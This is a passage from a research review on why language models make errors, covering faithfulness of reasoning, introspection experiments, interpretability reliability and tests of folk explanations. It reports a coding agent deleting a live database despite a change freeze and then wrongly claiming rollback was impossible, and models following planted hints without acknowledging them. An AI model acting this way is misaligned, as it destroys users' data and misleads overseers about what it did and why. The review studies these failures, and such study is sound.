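The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. When the team suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When the team changed the answer that the user suggested, the written steps in the cosine problem led to the new suggestion every time. In the square root problem, the model kept finding the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

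The researchers built these examples themselves and knew what to look for, so they have not shown that they could spot false reasoning in ordinary use. Their graphs also don't show why the model used the hint. Other researchers have seen the same behaviour on a larger scale. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used hints that researchers had planted in their prompts but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

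### Teaching a model to describe itself

Extra training might connect a model's descriptions to its computation if nothing in ordinary training does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. The hint changed the model's answer on about half of the questions, but without extra training, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

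The team trained a copy of Qwen and a Llama model on examples of how hints had affected Qwen's answers. Both models then predicted how hints would affect Qwen's answers. In a second task, they predicted how activation patching would change Qwen's output. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right in every part.

| Who predicts Qwen's behaviour | Effect of a hint | Effect of patching |
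|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, trained | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama, trained | 58.1 | 54.1 |

Li and colleagues don't report a separate false-positive rate. On the simpler question of whether the hint mattered at all, the trained Qwen scored 87 out of 100 and Llama scored 70.5 on a measure that penalises both false positives and misses.

A trained model can describe itself better than another model can, but part of this advantage may come from similarity. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B, its close relative Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 itself, while Qwen did worse. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work on models' judgements of language in which the advantage of asking the same model also came largely from similarity between models.

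Other studies trained models to report on their behaviour instead of their internals. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not yet written, such as whether the next number they gave would be even. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common behaviour. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict itself was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o trained to predict the same Llama model. The models still failed to predict longer outputs, such as stories. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its reply internally and then report the property in question. This process would let the model predict its reply but not explain why it gave that reply.

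Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing reasons. They trained GPT-4o on choices by 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each person's choices followed random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the training examples never stated those weights. The weights that GPT-4o later reported had a correlation of 0.54 with those it actually used, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o without this training, which could only guess. Practice at reporting weights raised the correlation to 0.74, so the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation. The study has no false-positive rate because the answers are weights on a scale. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the model introspected, since it may have learned a description of each preference along with the preference itself.

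Evidence on models without such training is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell if they had been writing at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick tokens. They did no better than chance or than other models judging the same text.

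### Noticing a planted thought

A stricter test is to change something inside a model and see whether the model reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told a model that a researcher might inject a thought. In some trials he steered it with a direction representing a word such as "bread", and in every trial he asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly.

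Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same directions did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

Several teams repeated the experiment in open models. Every column of the table except the last gives percentages of trials with an injection. The figures from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) are for the best layer in each column and exclude garbled replies. The last two rows come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

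| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20 | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3% |

Zero false alarms in 30 trials is weak evidence, because a true rate of up to about 10% could easily produce it. A report of an injected thought is nevertheless informative, whereas the lack of one is not. Suppose half the trials contain an injection and a model reports 20% of them with no false alarms. The probability of an injection when the model reports nothing is then still

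$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

The models were much better at noticing that something had been injected than at naming it. When Qwen named the wrong word, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of what the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson made a similar argument about people in 1977. If models explain ordinary errors in the same way, they might correctly report that something went wrong but invent the cause.

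*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced part of how Gemma detects an injection. By default, a group of features makes the model deny that it notices anything. Other features respond to the injection and suppress the denial, much as familiar names suppress the default refusal in Haiku. Before chat training, Gemma claimed to notice something in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was an injection. The ability to tell the two cases apart appears when developers train a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The table also shows that training a model to refuse can hide much of this ability, so a denial partly reflects how developers trained the model to talk about itself.

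The main dispute is over what the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some word. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, the models couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. A model could therefore pass the original test just by being sensitive to anything odd. Singh and colleagues could not run their version on Lindsey's models. In a different test, Lindsey found that Claude models could name an injected word while still copying out the text in front of them, so they did not simply confuse the word with the text.

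Tests of whether injections bias models towards "yes" have also given conflicting results. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 points on questions about injected thoughts and by less than 0.2 on plain factual questions, although the shift was sometimes even larger on confusing questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small open models, injections also pushed the answer towards "yes" on questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

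Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to asking a model about a mistake. He put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" direction into the model's activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as the text. The model was wrong to call the word intentional, because Lindsey had inserted it.

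### Explanations after a real error

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then told them the correct matches and asked what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. Stereotyping may well be the right explanation, since the model usually attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult. But the same model had the lowest accuracy (23%) and the highest stated confidence (88%) when it matched the answers without any context. The study used only three exam answers, so it can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a model can write convincingly about a bias while its judgements remain poor.

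The best-known example of a model explaining its own mistake came from Replit's coding agent. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the application's live database. When Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to Tom's Hardware.

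The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduces. Lemkin then found that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) also reports that Lemkin got the data back, but describes the recovery as manual. The Stack quotes documentation stating that a rollback includes database changes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

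The false statement about the rollback was about whether the product could restore a database, so even perfect introspection would not have prevented it. The agent needed to read the documentation or try the rollback. "Panicked" is a claim about the agent's internal state, and nobody has published a trace that could confirm it. A person might also write "panicked" in an apology, so a model that learned to explain mistakes from human writing could produce the word regardless of its internal state.

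### Questions worth asking

The most useful questions to ask a model about an error are ones whose answers the user can check. An agent can list the commands it ran, and the user can compare the list with the system's own log. It can also point to the documentation behind a claim, or redo a calculation showing each step. The answers may not reveal why the error happened, but they can help the user find it and see whether it can be reversed.

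Changing the prompt is usually a better way to find the cause of a mistake than asking the model. A user who suspects that a suggestion influenced the answer can remove it and ask again in a new conversation, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they varied the hint. Asking the model whether the suggestion mattered is unreliable, judging by how badly the untrained Qwen predicted the effect of hints.

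Asking a model why it got something wrong is useful only as a source of ideas to test. If the model replies that it misread a date, the user can write the date unambiguously and see whether the error disappears. It is safer not to suggest a cause in the question, because the model may work backwards from it, as Haiku did from the user's 4. Asking the model how sure it is may not help, because in Lee's study stated confidence did not predict accuracy for five of the six models, and some stated higher confidence when they were wrong.

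Training like that of Li and colleagues could make it more useful to ask a model directly what caused its mistakes. Even with such training, they advise checking a model's self-descriptions against experiments when the stakes are high.

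## How far the interpretability findings can be trusted

Measurements inside a model are a better guide to its mistakes than the model's own explanations, but researchers can misread those measurements. They choose which components to change and which prompts to test, and a change that corrects an answer does not always reveal what made it wrong. For example, two interpretability projects studied the well-known error of claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 in the same model, and they explained it in very different ways.

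### Why a model might put 9.11 above 9.8

Llama 3.1 8B often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and there are several folk explanations. One is that the model may treat 9.11 as larger because it has learned from many texts in which 9.11 comes after 9.8. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8, 11 September comes after 8 September, and Bible verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Another explanation is that the model reads "11" and "8" as separate tokens, and 11 is more than 8.

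If the model simply compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, it should make the same error with other pairs of decimals. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tried five pairs in two formats, one with "Answer:" at the end of the question and one with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. Sandoval then tried to repair the errors by changing the model's internal activity.

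| Numbers | With "Answer:" | With "Q:" and "A:" | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Still wrong |

A model that compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would get all five pairs wrong, but Llama got three of them right in both formats. It also got 9.8 and 9.11 right in the first format but not in the second. The folk explanations may help explain why this error is likely, but they can't explain why it depends on the format.

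### Two ways to correct the same error

The research lab Transluce used this question in 2024 to demonstrate Monitor, a tool that finds groups of related neurons that are active on a prompt. According to Sandoval, the neurons most suspected of causing the error were associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, and turning them down reduced the error rate by 21%.

This is evidence that those neurons contribute to the error, at least in the question-and-answer format, which Sandoval says was the only one the online tool supported. It seems to support the explanations about dates and verses, but errors remained, and a label such as "Bible verses" only describes texts on which the neurons are active. A neuron that responds to verse references might respond to any two numbers with punctuation between them. Turning it down could then change the comparison even if the Bible had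 nothing to do with the mistake.

In a comment on *introducing transluce a letter from the founders*, a reader describes using the same tool on a letter-counting error. Llama had said there are no r's in "berry". The reader suppressed neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and the model then answered "2". This result comes from one prompt, and the reader mentions no comparison with suppressing random neurons.

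Sandoval copied the attention patterns of layer 10 from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one, and the model gave the right answer in all 1,000 runs. Copying in the other direction produced the error every time. He reports that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough to correct the answer, that seven were too few, and that odd-numbered heads never worked. He concludes that even-numbered heads compare numbers.

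The evidence for this is much weaker than the reported numbers make it seem. The model always picked its most probable token, so the 1,000 runs repeated a single calculation. The repair worked for only one of the two pairs that the model got wrong, although the paper reports success for four pairs out of five. The paper's text also states that the repair always fails with fewer than eight heads, but a figure caption gives each even-numbered head a 100% success rate on its own.

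Sandoval also claims to have tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, with 50 trials each. That would require

$$2 \times (2^{16} - 1) \times 50 \approx 6.6 \text{ million runs}$$

The paper reports more than 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing time, so the trials can't all have been run as described. There is also little reason to expect a division between even- and odd-numbered heads, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and their numbers are just labels.

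If the basic repair is real, it shows that the format of this question affects what layer 10's attention heads gather, and that this affects the answer. It doesn't show that the model's even-numbered heads contain a general mechanism for comparing numbers. No one appears to have independently replicated Transluce's result or Sandoval's. Sandoval did try steering eight neurons he had identified with Monitor, without success, but he used a different prompt format from Transluce's and probably different neurons.

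Both interventions could still work, just as researchers can edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it. Researchers can therefore find a place to change the answer without finding what caused it.

### Measurements that miss what a model uses

Probes can read information that a model does not use, as they did in the image-counting transformers. Researchers can also overlook a component that matters. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much each attention head directly raised the logit of the wrong sign in their calculus problems. For late heads in Gemma, the direct contribution was zero, so researchers relying on this measure alone would have missed them. But switching those heads off changed the wrong sign's lead, because later MLP layers used what the heads had written to the residual stream.

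### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even if a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly, another circuit may do so too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including these two:

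$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b)$$

$$(a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a)$$

To explain the network, a researcher has to find out which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. Each of these circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of what its neurons did, for a total of about 45,500.

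The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two methods for computing XOR and searching for neurons whose activity matched the intermediate steps, using interventions similar to activation patching. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method, so the usual tests could not show which method the network used.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the team counts the same method as a separate explanation when different neurons carry it out. The networks were also tiny, and each learned only one task. When the team trained networks on up to four tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, so language models, which learn many tasks, may have fewer rival explanations. But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

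Nobody can search a language model this thoroughly, but something similar seems to happen there, since the neurons that predict confabulation are interchangeable and there are competing accounts of how Llama does addition.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the model. That may satisfy an engineer who wants a model to stop miscounting, but it is less satisfying to someone who wants to know why the model miscounted, which is the question folk explanations are meant to answer.

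### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Many explanations of errors depend on features, which researchers often extract with sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extracted features from untrained versions of the Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these features scored about as well as those of trained models on automated measures of interpretability. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about its input, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word even if the network does nothing useful with that information.

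Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying only those weights. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating features as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

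These findings weaken explanations that depend only on a feature's label. For example, Sandoval says eight heads are needed because together they activate five features, with labels such as "magnitude comparator". He acknowledges that these labels come from patterns of activity and that he has not tested what the features cause. The findings don't undermine experiments in which changing a feature changes a trained model's answer as predicted, such as the one that replaced the Texas features with those for California.

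### Testing attribution graphs on a known circuit

Several findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku rely on attribution graphs, which gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore not a random sample of what the model does, and errors that produce unclear graphs may have different causes from the published ones.

Researchers can check the method by applying it to a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with attribution graphs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain neurons lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

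The graph led to features for larger numbers without the laborious experiments the earlier study had needed. But these features did not reproduce the known mechanism very clearly. One of the most influential promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A feature that ranked 14th of 137 by influence promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

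Goodfire suggests that combining results from many prompts, as Hanna and colleagues did, might give a cleaner picture. The graphs of Haiku's errors each describe a single prompt, which is a reason to be cautious about them too.

Goodfire also notes that some of the narrow features resemble those in Haiku's addition circuit. If the method tends to split one general mechanism into many special cases, part of what looks like a lookup table in Haiku could be an artifact of the method. The experiments on journal dates show that Haiku uses these features, or something close to them, but they don't show that the model itself divides the work this way.

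### What makes a finding more reliable

Researchers can guard against many of these mistakes by preregistering predictions, testing new cases, using random controls and studying several models, as Agarwal and colleagues did. These precautions also make negative results more informative. When the team looked for an attention head that caused the wrong signs, the strongest head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the MLP layers, and switching it off changed no signs. In Qwen, switching off all the heads in an important late layer together corrected none of the 44 errors used for exploration or the 147 new ones. Testing several models can also show how far a result extends, as it did when Phi-4 resisted correction.

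Sandoval's repair would need a similar test. A researcher could collect several hundred pairs of numbers, use half to choose the heads, and measure the repair's effect on the other half. Comparing eight even-numbered heads with eight random ones would show whether the even numbering matters.

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims, and cite recent work that calls for researchers to make those claims falsifiable and reproducible. By these standards, the most reliable findings about errors are those that different teams reached with different models and tools. Several groups found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, and two found that a signal of familiarity affects whether a model answers. The evidence is weaker for Haiku's invented Karpathy paper and its false account of how it added 36 and 59, because each is a single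 case.

None of these precautions can rule out a second explanation that makes the same predictions. To choose between the two, researchers have to find a prompt or an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

### Small models and the state of the field

Most studies of errors use fairly small open models. Haiku was a commercial model, but outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on it. The shared pattern of carrying errors suggests, but doesn't prove, that some mechanisms also occur in larger models.

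The large laboratories also now focus less on explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

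According to Lindsey, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less about what they are doing. Lindsey also says that Anthropic needs to investigate why its models have behaved badly in real incidents, and that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate internal activity into text are improving, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

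One of these translation methods is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns a piece of internal activity into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. The team found that the descriptions became more informative during training. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description could help with reconstruction and still contain false details. It therefore matters that the team also checked its case studies with independent methods.

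Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding models in full. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in early image models mostly to fixable design problems and weak tools, and presents this view as a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to their private designs.

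If Cammarata is right, researchers could rely less on sparse autoencoders and avoid some of their problems, but they would still have to work out which neurons produce a particular error. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits gave the right answers before anyone had interpreted the neurons.

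## How often the folk explanations are right

No study appears to have measured how often folk explanations of model errors are right. Researchers have tested particular explanations of particular errors, but counting how many explanations proved correct would reveal little about errors in general.

Researchers trace an unrepresentative sample of errors. People notice errors such as the miscounted r's in "strawberry" because they are odd. Researchers then favour errors that suit their tools, usually a single wrong token from a fairly small model. They also have more reason to publish a surprising mechanism than an expected one. Lindsey and colleagues call their own cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

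An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that folk explanations are right about 70% of errors, and that researchers publish half of their refutations but only a tenth of their confirmations. The share of published results that support the folk explanation is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

Someone who read all of these papers would think folk explanations were usually wrong. To measure how often they are actually right, researchers would have to draw errors at random from ordinary use, ask people to explain them, and only then trace the mechanisms.

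### Predictions made before the measurement

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one case in which experts predicted a mechanism before measuring it. The company's researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, using two parallel paths to choose the last word of a line, one to make it fit the meaning and one to make it rhyme. They "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead", but found that it did.

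These researchers study language models for a living, and their guess was much like the popular one. But this is one guess by one team, which may have mentioned it because it was wrong.

Experts can do better once they have some measurements. In a study that traced wrong signs in matrix and calculus problems, the researchers got most of their preregistered predictions right, but they made them after exploring similar cases. Their success shows that their findings carried over to new cases, but it doesn't show that their intuitions were good.

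### Three tests for an explanation

An explanation of an error can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it needs three separate tests:

- Does it predict which inputs fail?
- Does it name the right part of the process?
- Does the fix it suggests work?

An explanation passes the first test only if it predicts failures better than its rivals. Nearly every explanation of arithmetic errors predicts that long sums are harder than short ones, so confirming this does not favor one over another. The second test requires measurements inside the model, or at least an experiment that separates one stage of the process from another.

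The third test is the easiest for a user to run, but also the easiest to misread, because a fix can work for a reason unrelated to the explanation. For example, spelling out a word gives a model the separate letters, but it also lets the model keep a running count.

"It's just autocomplete" is the broadest folk explanation because people apply it to every kind of error. Researchers have gathered evidence on it for all three tests.

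### Where "just autocomplete" predicts the errors

The best evidence for this explanation comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the source of the figures on GPT-4's counting and deciphering. They worked out from the training task which problems should be hard, and then tested five models on 11 tasks. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule:

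$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the input fits a possible answer, and the second measures how probable that answer is as a piece of text. A coded message has only one correct solution, so the second factor should make no difference. But if the model estimates the fit imprecisely, several answers remain possible, and the model is more likely to output the more probable text.

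One of the coded sentences ended "their names were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted", a one-letter difference that makes the sentence far more ordinary. Suppose the model's reading of the code gives odds of 5 to 1 for "chanted", while ordinary English usage gives odds of 20 to 1 for "changed". Multiplying these odds gives 4 to 1 for the wrong word. If the model read the code more precisely, with odds of 1,000 to 1 for "chanted", the combined odds would be 50 to 1 for the right word.

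The predictions were largely correct. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy ranged from 83% for probable answers to 2% for improbable ones.

Rare tasks were also harder than common ones that need the same procedure. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Web text mostly uses shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for each of these, but less than 3% for every other shift. Knowing how often each shift appears online would have been enough to predict which ones would fail. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference, because tokens hide the letters no more with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13.

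McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which a next-word predictor should struggle, so their results don't show what share of errors in ordinary use comes from this cause. They also note that any system that learns statistically would probably do worse on rare tasks. Their evidence therefore supports the explanation "it learned from frequencies" more directly than "it predicts the next word".

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no hidden message, so every shift was equally plausible, but each model strongly preferred some shifts to others. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model falls back on what is probable when the input doesn't determine the answer. However, the models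 had different preferences. If the preferences reflected only how common each shift is online, they should have been similar, unless the models' training texts differed a great deal.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

If models make errors because they produce the most probable next word, letting them work through a problem before answering should help. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. o1 did much better than the earlier models on rare tasks, but its accuracy at deciphering still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

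On most tasks, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one. The difference returned when the team made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". O1 correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters, so the explanation still predicted effort when o1 made almost no errors.

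Instructions can help too. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that writes out a strategy for a task and adds it to the prompt. The method improved deciphering most for uncommon shifts, possibly because the strategy covers letters that wrap from one end of the alphabet to the other. It did not help in every case, and GPT-4o got worse at a shift of 10.

The explanation does less well on questions about nested sentences. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used such questions to test whether models follow grammar or rely on plausibility. Without reasoning, Claude correctly answered 18.0% of hard questions about heavily nested sentences when the sentences were plausible and 15.6% when they were implausible. Plausibility made little difference, so the nesting itself must have caused most of the errors. Reasoning raised the two figures to 58.8% and 60.8%. On easy questions,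 reasoning helped Claude much more with implausible sentences (48.9 points) than with plausible ones (13.7), which suggests that it had been relying on plausibility there. Gemini and DeepSeek, however, gained more on plausible sentences.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The second test is whether "just autocomplete" describes what happens inside the model. In the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied most closely, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku's second line ends in "a starving rabbit". At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

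When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Changing the planned word had an effect only when the change was made at the line break. The plan also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. For example, the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

Other models do this less, or not at all. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last word, which is what the Anthropic researchers had expected of Haiku. Gemma did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a comma because it was planning to write a "1" several tokens later. When the team suppressed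 the features for "1", it closed the bracket instead.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if it represents a later word in a way that causes it to write that word, and that representation also shapes the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common word, while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" where it was needed.

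In couplets, even that model seldom planned far ahead. It usually retrieved the first line's rhyming sound near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen could switch the larger models to a different rhyme about 40% of the time by changing features at the end of the first line. But the words the models then wrote before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words did.

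In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, though the test used only five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models, because they kept using the last word of the first line. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models planned at the line break.

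*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that all 23 models it tested could choose an article to suit an answer they had not yet written. This seems to conflict with the failures of the smallest Qwen models, but the study steered the models towards particular answers, and they may rarely show this ability without steering.

"Just autocomplete" is wrong about how Haiku computes its couplets but nearly right about how Gemma-2-2B does. Planning is also compatible with next-word training, since representing where a sentence is going can help a model predict the next word. Because these experiments examined successful rhymes, they are stronger evidence against "just autocomplete" as a full account of a model than as an explanation of its errors. In some errors, such as Qwen's tendency to answer "1", a common token does seem to displace the right one in the last layers.

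### The verdicts

The table applies the three tests to eleven folk explanations. The last column gives the fix each explanation suggests, if there is an obvious one. "(Small models)" marks verdicts that rest only on open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The verdicts are judgements, and some borderline ones could reasonably go the other way.

| Explanation | Predicts which inputs fail? | Names the right part? | Does its fix work? |
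|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot see letters | Poorly for counts, better for locating a letter | Partly (small models) | Supply the letters: little help |
| It is just autocomplete | Yes, in most tests | Partly; varies by model | Let it reason first: helps, but the pattern remains |
| It memorised its sums | Largely untested | Only for the smallest steps | Train it on more examples: not enough for multiplication (small models) |
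| It writes plausible digits | No | Seldom (small models) | Let it run code: works |
| It has no entry for the fact | Partly | Often in weaker models, seldom in leading ones | Rewrite the entry: works, even in unlikely layers (small models) |
| It is a blurred copy of the web | Yes, for rare facts | Mainly in weaker models | Use a larger model: helps, but recall still fails |
| Its data were wrong | No evidence | Errors arise without it (small models) | Clean the data: no evidence |
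| It does not know what it does not know | Only on familiar subjects (small models) | Wrong for unfamiliar names | Rules out training it to decline, which partly works (small models) |
| It always guesses | Poorly; models differ | Right about training only | Penalise wrong answers: no evidence |
| It is lying | No evidence | No, in the few cases traced | No evidence |
| It can tell us why it erred | No (small models) | No, in the few cases traced | Ask it: unreliable without special training (small models) |

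None of the eleven explanations passes all three tests without qualification. Folk explanations could still be right about most of the errors people meet, because some errors are much more common than others. Missing facts, for example, may explain most wrong answers about obscure people.

Five of the 33 cells have no evidence, and two of those five are for the bad-data explanation. Another nine have evidence only from small models.

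### Good predictions from a wrong cause

The two explanations that predict failures best are "just autocomplete" and "a blurred copy of the web". Both amount to the claim that a model does worse on whatever was rare in its training text. They are much less reliable as accounts of what goes wrong inside the model. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had stored nearly all the rare facts from Wikipedia and mainly had trouble recalling them, whereas a blurred copy should have lost them.

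Explanations that point to a specific part of the model have a different weakness. Tokens do hide letters, models do store one-digit sums, and facts are in the weights, but many of the errors researchers have traced arose later, when the model had to use the information it had.

This pattern is tentative because most evidence about which inputs lead to errors comes from large commercial models, while most evidence about mechanisms comes from small open ones. An explanation might appear to predict errors well but be wrong about their cause partly because researchers tested its predictions and its mechanism on different models.

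The third test does little to distinguish between the explanations. Writing out the steps helps models count letters, count list items, do arithmetic and recall facts, so almost any explanation that implies it should help will seem to be confirmed.

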